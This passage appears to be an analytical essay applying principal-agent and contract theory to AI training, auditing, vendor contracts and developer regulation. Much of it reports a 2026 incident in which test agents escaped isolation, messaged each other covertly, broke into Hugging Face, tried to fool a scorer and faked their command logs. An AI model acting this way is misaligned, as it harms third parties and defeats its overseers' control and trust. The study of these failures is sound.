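Finally, the trainer can't deduce that the model worked hard, as the principal can about the agent, because a partly trained model may not choose what earns it the most reward. In the example, 30 of the 40 failures come from unchecked code, so a failure is evidence that the model skipped the check, raising the probability from 50% to 75%. If training succeeds and the model checks 99 times in 100, about 97% of the failures follow a check. Most penalties then fall on runs that did what the trainer wanted, as in the contract, but she knows this only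 if she has measured how often the model checks.

The rewards used in AI training may also leave things out. Researchers have compared them to incomplete contracts since at least 2018, and Wang and Huang argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) that a system trained on a reward covering only some aspects of quality will neglect the rest.

### A solver and an auditor

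Someone also has to check the outputs before a penalty can follow. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a second model that does the checking and learns from its own rewards. They start from Becker's account of crime, but in their model the chance of detection depends on what the auditor gains from checking. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that a model reasons about its rewards.

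A solver model gives an answer that is either aligned or misaligned, such as a persuasive but wrong one, and an auditor model decides whether to audit it. The solver receives r_A unless an audit exposes a misaligned answer, which lowers its reward to r_M. A misaligned answer also gives the solver an extra benefit Ω, because ordinary training on human ratings can reward plausible guesses. The auditor loses r_audit for every audit, gains r_catch for exposing a misaligned answer, and loses a further r_fp for auditing an aligned one.

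Let p be the share of aligned answers and q the share of answers the auditor audits. The gains are then

solver's gain from an aligned answer: q(r_A − r_M) − Ω

auditor's gain from an audit: (1 − p)r_catch − p × r_fp − r_audit

Suppose Ω is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, and r_catch is larger than r_audit. If the solver always gave aligned answers, the auditor would lose by auditing and would stop. The solver would then gain from misaligned answers, the auditor would start auditing again, and the solver would go back to aligned ones. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which both gains are zero:

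p = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

q = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for the auditor's behaviour, and the auditor's rewards appear only in the formula for the solver's. For example, if Ω is 1, r_catch is 9, r_fp is 1 and r_audit is 1, then 80% of answers are aligned, whatever the solver's penalty is.

| Penalty gap, r_A − r_M | Audit rate | Misaligned answers | Misaligned and caught | Misaligned and missed |
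|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 18% |

Making the penalty five times larger cuts the audit rate to a fifth of its previous level and leaves the misconduct rate unchanged, so more bad answers go undetected. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 9 to 19 would halve the share of misaligned answers to 10%. The river court that fined only when guilt seemed likely enough had the same problem: a larger fine did not reduce the number of farmers who dumped.

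Political scientists and economists who study inspection games call this result the "paradox of penalties", and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim it as their own. In an inspection game, one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. In laboratory experiments with people, higher penalties reduce inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders respond to them more than it predicts.

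The equilibrium is also a poor forecast of where training will end. Agarwal and colleagues warn that it is generally "not a stable attractor", so learning need not settle there, and that the models' parameters may not be able to produce it. If misaligned answers fall slightly below 20%, auditing brings the auditor less reward than not auditing, so the audit rate drifts down until misaligned answers again bring the solver more reward than aligned ones. The two rates can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The principal would prefer the solver to always give aligned answers and the auditor to never audit, but with fixed rewards neither model would stay there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards throughout training to keep the models near that point.

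They also sketch a protocol that is closer to commitment. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of the others that neither model can predict. With a penalty gap of 10 and a judge who is always right, reviewing slightly more than 10% of answers would deter the solver even if the auditor never flagged anything. The judge would then find nothing wrong, but the principal would have to keep paying for the reviews, just as the teacher has to give the test even though her pupils have studied.

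If verdicts can be wrong, some aligned answers receive penalties too. Suppose that, of the answers it checks, an audit penalizes 80% of misaligned ones and 20% of aligned ones. With the gap of 10, the audit rate that leaves the solver indifferent between the two rises from 10% to about 17%, and about 3% of all aligned answers receive the penalty.

### What the coding experiment found

Agarwal and colleagues tested changes in rewards on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with one copy as solver and another as auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. Standard tests then showed whether the program worked, so the experiment needed no judge.

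They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program that passed the auditor, 0.5 to a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 to an abstention, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to a wrong program that the auditor missed. These values measured what the principal wanted. The two models trained on separate rewards. In each of 80 rounds, a controller picked one of eight reward schedules, favouring those that had recently led to good results but still trying the others.

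On 200 held-out tasks, the solver initially submitted wrong programs in 61.9% of attempts, counting abstentions as attempts. Changing rewards reduced this to 28.6%, a reported 52% reduction from the 59.8% reached by the best baseline, which trained both models on the default schedule throughout. The rate was 60.8% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 and 62.2% when only the solver was trained. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards, 32% lower than the 84% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

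Much of the improvement came from abstaining. A solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining submitted wrong programs only 1% of the time, because it abstained on 97.5% of attempts, so a low rate of wrong programs can mean little. The solver trained with changing rewards chose its abstentions well. When the experimenters forced it to answer, it failed on 99% of the LiveCodeBench tasks it would have skipped, compared with 85% of all the tasks. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench tasks overall than the solver trained on fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and by the principal's own values it did worse than the original, untrained model.

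Auditing did collapse under the default schedule, as the theory predicts can happen. As the solver improved, the auditor had too little reward for testing programs, and in a check at round 46 it let them pass untested 99.7% of the time.

The evidence that changing the rewards solves this problem is weaker. Each scheme had a single training run, and by the end the controller rated all eight schedules almost equally, from 0.260 to 0.278, and the default ranked third. The gain could have come from switching between schedules or from chance. The experiment also compared whole schemes, so it doesn't show what a larger penalty for the solver would do by itself.

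### When the vendor is the agent

The standard theory fits better when the agent is a company that runs the model. A company wants money, pays for its own computing and can turn down a contract, so it has a participation constraint. The provider who could secretly train a classifier on too little data was one example. A vendor of text generation is similarly tempted to use a cheaper model, since a client who pays a fixed price per word can't easily tell which model wrote the answer.

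*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a client who pays a vendor according to an automatic quality grade. The client doesn't know the vendor's costs, only an upper bound on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. Payments cannot be negative, and the vendor is risk neutral. The best contracts are again statistical tests, now for any number of cheaper models. A test that minimizes the sum of error rates, like the classifier's, gives the smallest maximum payment, while a different test gives the smallest average payment.

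Suppose the large model costs 1 more to run than the small one, and grades come out as follows.

| Grade | Large model | Small model | l(x) | Pay, smallest maximum | Pay, smallest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Excellent | 30% | 10% | 3 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Average payment for the large model | | | | 2.67 | 1.50 |

Both contracts make the large model worth its extra cost to the vendor. The contract with the smallest maximum payment leaves an honest vendor unpaid 20% of the time. The contract with the smallest average payment pays only for the grade with the highest likelihood ratio, which leaves an honest vendor unpaid 70% of the time. Saig and colleagues note that a risk-averse vendor might well refuse the second contract.

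They also calculated contracts from benchmark results for three sizes of Meta's Llama models. The easier set of programming problems required higher payments than the harder one. The large model's advantage over the smaller ones was narrower on the easier set, so success was weaker evidence of which model the vendor had used. Not knowing the vendor's exact costs raised the payment for success by about 15%.

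Good grading is expensive, so a client can save money by grading closely only some of the time. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study contracts in which the client sees a cheap signal and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. One example uses data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of answers to 805 prompts, and the vendor can use any of three OpenAI models. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The best contract paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspection, inspected every short answer, and paid $0.47 if the short answer beat GPT-4 Turbo's. It was worth 14% more to the client than the closest non-adaptive contract. Length was an awkward signal because one of the cheaper models tended to write longer answers than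 the most expensive one.

Holmstrom suggested seeking more information after a bad enough outcome, but in a second case, on software repairs, the best policy depended on the price of inspection. When inspection was cheap, the client ran more tests after the first ones all succeeded. At higher prices she ran more only after the first ones all failed, and at the highest prices she ran no more tests.

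If the client can inspect at random and commit to the odds, there is again no best contract, as in Mirrlees's problem. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and a good result must bring the vendor 2 on average. The client can inspect every job and pay 2, or inspect one job in a hundred and pay 200, which cuts her inspection cost to 0.01 per job. She can always cut it further by inspecting less often and paying more. Saig and colleagues prove that a best contract exists if inspection can only lower the payment, or if the client can't commit to the odds. Without commitment, she inspects at random only when she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, like the auditor in the solver's game.

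### Whether models respond to stated incentives

A language model could respond to a contract without further training if describing the rewards in its instructions changed its behavior.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports 240 runs with two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, each with a checkable result. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats such an allocation as a real incentive when it depends on the agent's past results and affects what the agent can do. But more computing power may simply make a model more capable, so this gain doesn't show that the model tried harder to earn anything. One passage also attributes the paper's empirical claims to a simulation, which leaves the status of the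 240 runs unclear.

Models do respond when the payoffs are numbers in a game. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) adapts Holmström's 1982 model of teams, in which each member bears the whole cost of his effort but receives only a share of what it produces. A language model can either answer its own question and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee k to discover a hidden hazard in another agent's task. Paying the fee earns the team 1, of which the model receives a share α. Paying is always better for the team in this game, but it is better for the model only if α is above 0.35 + k.

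Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and recorded 3,015 decisions per model, using nine different fees. The table shows how often each of three models paid when paying was slightly worse for it, equally good or slightly better.

| Model | Worse by 0.05 | Equal | Better by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
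| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 paid more than half the time at every fee and share. Muse paid 23 percentage points more often when its share was larger, but Fable only 5 points more often. Fable paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying lowered its own payoff, although it ranked the payoffs correctly every time. Opus paid in 46.3% of such decisions, so its switch near the boundary describes only part of its behaviour. In their written explanations, the models sometimes acknowledged the private loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe. But in the full game, where the partner's behaviour was not fixed, Fable paid in 56% of cases when the fee was zero and in only 6% when it was 0.15.

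The two studies are compatible because a model can follow a payoff formula in a game without working harder for a promised reward. Malenfant's models had an explicit numerical payoff to weigh, while Su tested whether talk of incentives improved work on ordinary tasks. Malenfant's fixed-partner game involved no chance after the model chose, so it can't show how a model would respond to a schedule that sometimes penalizes it for bad luck.

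Malenfant also used a program that repeatedly rewrote the models' instructions to raise their scores in the full game. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid to discover the hazard fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the original version of the game, the dangerous option was always the one that looked most valuable, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. One change to the pattern cut team success to 12.5%, and another cut it to zero. Holmström's principal can treat the probability of success without effort as fixed. Here, optimizing for the outcome raised that probability, and once Muse could succeed without paying, a reward for team success gave it no reason to look for the hazard.

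## Acting on evidence that an AI system misbehaved (2025 and 2026)

When an AI system breaks a rule, its developer has to decide whether to keep running it. The developer may also want to respond in a way that improves how other systems or companies behave later. Both decisions use the same evidence, but only the first depends on how likely it is that this system is bad.

### One warning, two decisions

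Suppose a bad AI system breaks rules when that helps it finish a task, and a monitor raises a warning in 30% of its runs and in 1% of a good system's runs. The developer can use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of the probability that a given system is bad.

| Probability that the system is bad, before the run | After a run with a warning | After a run without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.07% |
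| 1% | 23% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 88% | 15% |

Containment means limiting what a system can do, for example by stopping a run, cutting its network access or withdrawing it altogether. It protects people from what the system would do next, so the decision should depend on the stakes and the updated probability that the system is bad. If leaving a bad system running does 20 times as much harm as needlessly stopping a good one, the developer should contain any system whose probability of being bad is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the first row, the probability stays below this threshold even after a warning. In the second, a warning raises it above the threshold. In the third, it was above the threshold before the run, so the developer should already have contained the system, and a run without a warning is no reason to release it.

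Suppose an AI system can choose to behave well or badly, gains 1 by behaving badly, and loses X whenever the monitor raises a warning. Behaving badly raises the chance of a warning by 29 percentage points, so X must be at least 1/0.29, or about 3.45, to deter bad behavior. A well-behaved system then loses about 0.03 per run on average from false warnings. As in Holmström's formula, the penalty depends on how likely a warning is from a system that behaves well and from one that behaves badly, not on the developer's opinion of this particular system.

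A developer can go wrong by using either number for the wrong decision. If penalties are scaled to the probability of guilt, they will shrink as systems improve, as happened with the court that stopped fining farmers once nobody dumped. If the developer decides whether to contain a system based only on how strong the warning is, it will treat the cases in the first and third rows alike.

Decisions about containment must also take into account the runs that set off no warning. One warning in eleven runs slightly lowers a 1% estimate that the system is bad, because a bad system would probably have set off more warnings. Two warnings in two runs raise the same estimate to 90%, but only if the runs are independent. If both runs hit the same broken task, or one system copied the other, the second warning adds little evidence.

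### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent (a copy of a model that works by itself, using computer tools) has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards its public products have. It also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

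OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how this failed. Agents found flaws in the server that supplied their software packages and used the server to reach the internet. They also left one another messages in the names of directories on it. Between 10 and 13 July, they used passwords and access keys that people had exposed online, and previously unknown flaws, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later.

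OpenAI first explained the models' behaviour as an attempt to get the answers. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Fortune (2026) gave the same motive a week later and added that the agents might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, suggests instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents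 had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they already had the answers. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw.

OpenAI's version of the test lacked that check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and passed. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this for no gain in score.

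The two August accounts partly disagree. OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. METR's account is better supported for the days it covers, because it rests on the reasons the agents gave as they joined. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, found in a summary under the same title that the most common reason was to learn about the scorer, followed by finding solutions and getting access to shared tools. However, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity.

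Both accounts show agents recognising a limit and crossing it, though neither suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. METR found that agents described the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. OpenAI quotes one agent that hesitated because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

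A system that will break into a company to pass a test needs much the same containment as one that aims to do damage, but the remedy depends on the motive. If agents attack because they cannot complete a task honestly, the developer can repair the tasks and train the models to stop. Those fixes would do little about a system that aimed to do damage.

The tasks were partly to blame. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Whether a task was possible is useful evidence, just as proof of a fire was for the employer. If a good system raised a warning in 10% of its runs on impossible tasks, instead of 1%, a warning on such a task would raise a 1% estimate that the system is bad to only 3%, not 23%. This makes the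 warning weaker evidence but doesn't excuse the attack, because the agents that refused may well have been stuck too.

### What a deterrent would need

A developer who wanted to deter AI systems the way a contract deters a worker would need systems that respond to penalties. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) write that money can motivate human workers, but that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives is "less clear" and depends on their training. They still recommend modelling an AI agent as if it maximised its payment minus its costs, and admit that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. The experiments in the previous section also gave mixed results, with models ignoring incentives described in a prompt but following payoffs in a game.

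The Hugging Face agents spent days trying to avoid a penalty that did not exist, which they had inferred from a published paper. An incentive schedule influences an agent through what the agent believes about it, and OpenAI had never told these agents how it would score them. They also responded in the wrong way, by disguising the cheating instead of giving it up.

Some agents thought they had nothing left to lose. An agent that had seen the reverse-engineered flag called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did next. Other agents recruited these agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' runs but might help the group learn about the scorer. This is the problem of limited liability again, because a further penalty can't deter an agent that already expects the lowest possible score. Other agents took similar risks with nothing to gain,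 and their reasoning explained that the results would help their peers. A penalty on an agent's own score does little to deter an agent that is willing to sacrifice that score.

The developer would also have to keep to the schedule after a model misbehaved. The model would still be as useful as before, so withdrawing it would cost the developer money, much as dismissing a capable worker costs an employer. Even stopping a test has a downside. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

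OpenAI has since adopted a rule that leaves less to judgement in the moment. For the most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Many pauses will interrupt harmless runs, which is tolerable because a pause sacrifices little. This also makes it easier to believe that OpenAI will keep to the rule than that any developer would retire its best-selling model.

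One would also have to know how often good and bad systems set off each warning, and the evidence on this is poor. METR's automated search found that at least 20% of the agents in its transcripts had shown clear interest in tampering with their own records, but earlier searches with looser criteria had put the share nearer 50%. The agents' surroundings mattered even more than the definition. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. So the same models could look almost harmless or almost uniformly dangerous, depending on whether they had found one another. The 700 attackers also can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence about how the models behave alone, because they were persuading each other.

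OpenAI's later tests show the same sensitivity. When OpenAI ran the models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is a reason to worry less about the public product, but it doesn't show how the models would behave without those protections.

The Decoder reports that METR, which has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, wants developers to log every case systematically and have independent researchers examine the motives behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives. Logs of ordinary runs would be as valuable, because a warning is weak evidence unless we know how often well-behaved systems also trigger it.

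Finally, the penalties must not make the evidence unreliable. Penalizing a warning sign in training can teach a model to hide the sign and continue the behaviour. OpenAI researchers found this in 2025 when they penalized a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning.

The July transcripts fit this. The agents worked hard to doctor the record of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read. METR found 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, though every fake METR noticed was a small and obvious test.

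The agents showed no such interest in altering their written reasoning, where they openly discussed the cheating. METR is not sure why, but suggests the reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. If so, the investigators could rely on the reasoning partly because nobody had penalized the agents for what they wrote in it.

### What OpenAI did

| OpenAI's response | As containment | As an incentive for AI systems |
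|---|---|---|
| Deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack | Strong | Only if later models learn of it and care |
| Isolated its test environments more strictly | Strong, whatever the system is like | None |
| Paused some training of its latest models and held back the largest planned run | Strong while it lasts | None |
| Required monitoring of models' reasoning, with the 30-minute rule | Good if the monitor catches the behaviour | Possible, if a model acts to avoid losing its run |
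| Began training models to stop or ask when a task is broken | None at first | Works by changing the model |

Withdrawing the research model is easy to justify as containment. After what it did, the probability of further trouble was too high to accept under almost any earlier estimate of its character. OpenAI had never intended to release it, so giving it up was also a smaller loss than withdrawing a product. The one drawback is that OpenAI restricted the model from research access too. Researchers who could run it in a sealed environment might learn how it behaves on tasks that are possible, or without the message board, and so which parts of the July behaviour came from the model itself.

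The withdrawal is doubtful as an incentive. Later models may well train on text that describes it, but a model could learn from it either to behave or to avoid discovery, and the agents in July chose disguise when they believed a check was coming. Neither August account contains evidence that OpenAI meant the withdrawal as a warning to other models.

Stricter isolation can be justified without a finding about any particular system. It makes sense whenever the probability that some future model will try to get out, multiplied by the harm that would result, exceeds the cost of the barriers. The pause in training can be justified in the same way. OpenAI says it used the time to test the security of its research systems and moved staff to work on safety.

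Monitoring depends on the warning sign, so its value depends on that sign's error rates. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors with the incident in mind, to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new kind.

The change in training comes closest to contract design. On an impossible task in ExploitGym, an honest agent failed whatever it did. Suppose a pass scores 1, anything else scores 0, and cheating produces a pass one time in twenty. Cheating then has an expected score of 0.05 and honesty has 0, and no score below 0 is available to deter cheating. If reporting that the task is broken scores 0.2, honesty is the better choice. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward this kind of honesty.

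The grader then has to know which tasks are broken. Otherwise, an agent with a 10% chance of solving a hard but possible task would also do better to report it as broken, like the solver in the coding experiment that learned to abstain. The 198 tasks that no model has solved may still be solvable. OpenAI also often wants a capable agent to hunt for shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating in training.

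### The developer as the agent

A company that develops AI, like a vendor of AI services, fits the standard model better than its systems do, because it can read a schedule of fines and chooses how much to spend on precautions that outsiders can't see. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give a small example. In 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, complained that it had become worse at complex work. The tool's creator attributed this to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. Both changes reduced the company's costs, but they also made the tool faster, so saving money may not have been the purpose.

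The principal is then the public, or a regulator acting for it, which could fine the developer after every serious incident or only when investigators prove that the developer was careless. Suppose precautions cost 4 million a year and reduce the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that, after an incident, investigators find proof of carelessness against 70% of careless developers and, mistakenly, against 5% of careful ones.

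| What triggers the fine | Careful developers fined each year | Careless developers fined each year | Smallest fine that makes precautions worthwhile | Careful developer's average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious incident | 2% | 10% | 50 million | 1 million |
| An incident and proof of carelessness | 0.1% | 7% | 58 million | 0.06 million |
| The same, if careless developers leave few records | 0.1% | 2% | 211 million | 0.21 million |

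Requiring proof of carelessness protects unlucky careful developers almost completely, and the fine barely has to rise. This illustrates the informativeness principle. The last row assumes that careless developers keep so few records that investigators can prove carelessness in only 20% of cases, which makes the necessary fine more than three times as large. A fine for every incident avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing what the developer did.

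Fines have a different weakness when only the developer knows about the incident. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, so OpenAI could have been fined for it without OpenAI's help. But agents had been leaving messages on OpenAI's package server since May and had taken administrator control of it in June, and the public learned of this because OpenAI disclosed it. Fining OpenAI for such episodes would give the next company a reason to say nothing. The METR investigators had a similar concern. They wrote that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

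A regulator can deal with this by setting a higher fine for hiding an incident than for reporting one. If one hidden incident in four comes to light anyway, the fine for hiding one has to be at least four times the fine for reporting it. The regulator must then keep to the lower fine when a company reports an incident. After a frightening disclosure there will be pressure to punish the honest company more harshly, and if the regulator gives way, other companies will hide later incidents.

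Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Besides the alert of 27 June, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package server. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the server, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

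Other evidence favors OpenAI. The company had tested its barriers, the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws, and it told the server's maker about the first flaw within about a day. Outcome bias will also make the June decision look worse to people who know that a break-in followed. A fine should depend on how much more likely a careless developer would have been than a careful one to let that run continue, and nobody has the figures.

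Nearly all the evidence about OpenAI's own conduct also comes from OpenAI. The agreement with METR covered what the agents did and why, but not how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled its investigation. It also let OpenAI redact anything that was not public. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. The outside investigators therefore examined the AI systems closely but hardly examined the company, which is the party a fine could influence.

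As with the insurance deductible, the size of the damage is a poor guide to the size of the fine. An ignored alert that led to nothing may show carelessness as clearly as one that led to a break-in. This matters especially for AI, because the worst accidents people fear would cost far more than any company could pay. Fines would therefore have to come earlier, for lapses where the company can still pay the full amount.

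### A pledge to pause

Developers have also tried to bind themselves. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate for them. It dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The company reasoned that if one developer stops while less careful ones continue, those developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Critics object that a promise to stop only matters when stopping hurts the company, and that it hurts most when rivals are close behind, so the new condition removes the pledge in the case it was meant for.

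Both arguments have force. Anthropic is right that a pause may do good only if others pause too, and a promise that depends on what others do can still be binding, just as a contract can depend on the outcome. The weakness is that Anthropic could change its policy without anyone's consent, because nobody else was a party to it, whereas an employer who wants to soften a contract needs the worker's consent. The new condition also leaves the decision to Anthropic, which judges whether its own lead is significant, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment.

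The company changed its pledge publicly and before any announced breach, which is better than breaking it quietly. The change still shows that a voluntary pledge like this lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

OpenAI's pause in August shows that companies do sometimes stop at considerable cost. But the pause followed a break-in that had embarrassed the company and alarmed its staff, and OpenAI chose when it began and what it covered. Before July, nobody could have relied on a pause happening. For the prospect of a pause to influence a developer's conduct, a rule would have to name the sign that triggers it, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether that sign has appeared.
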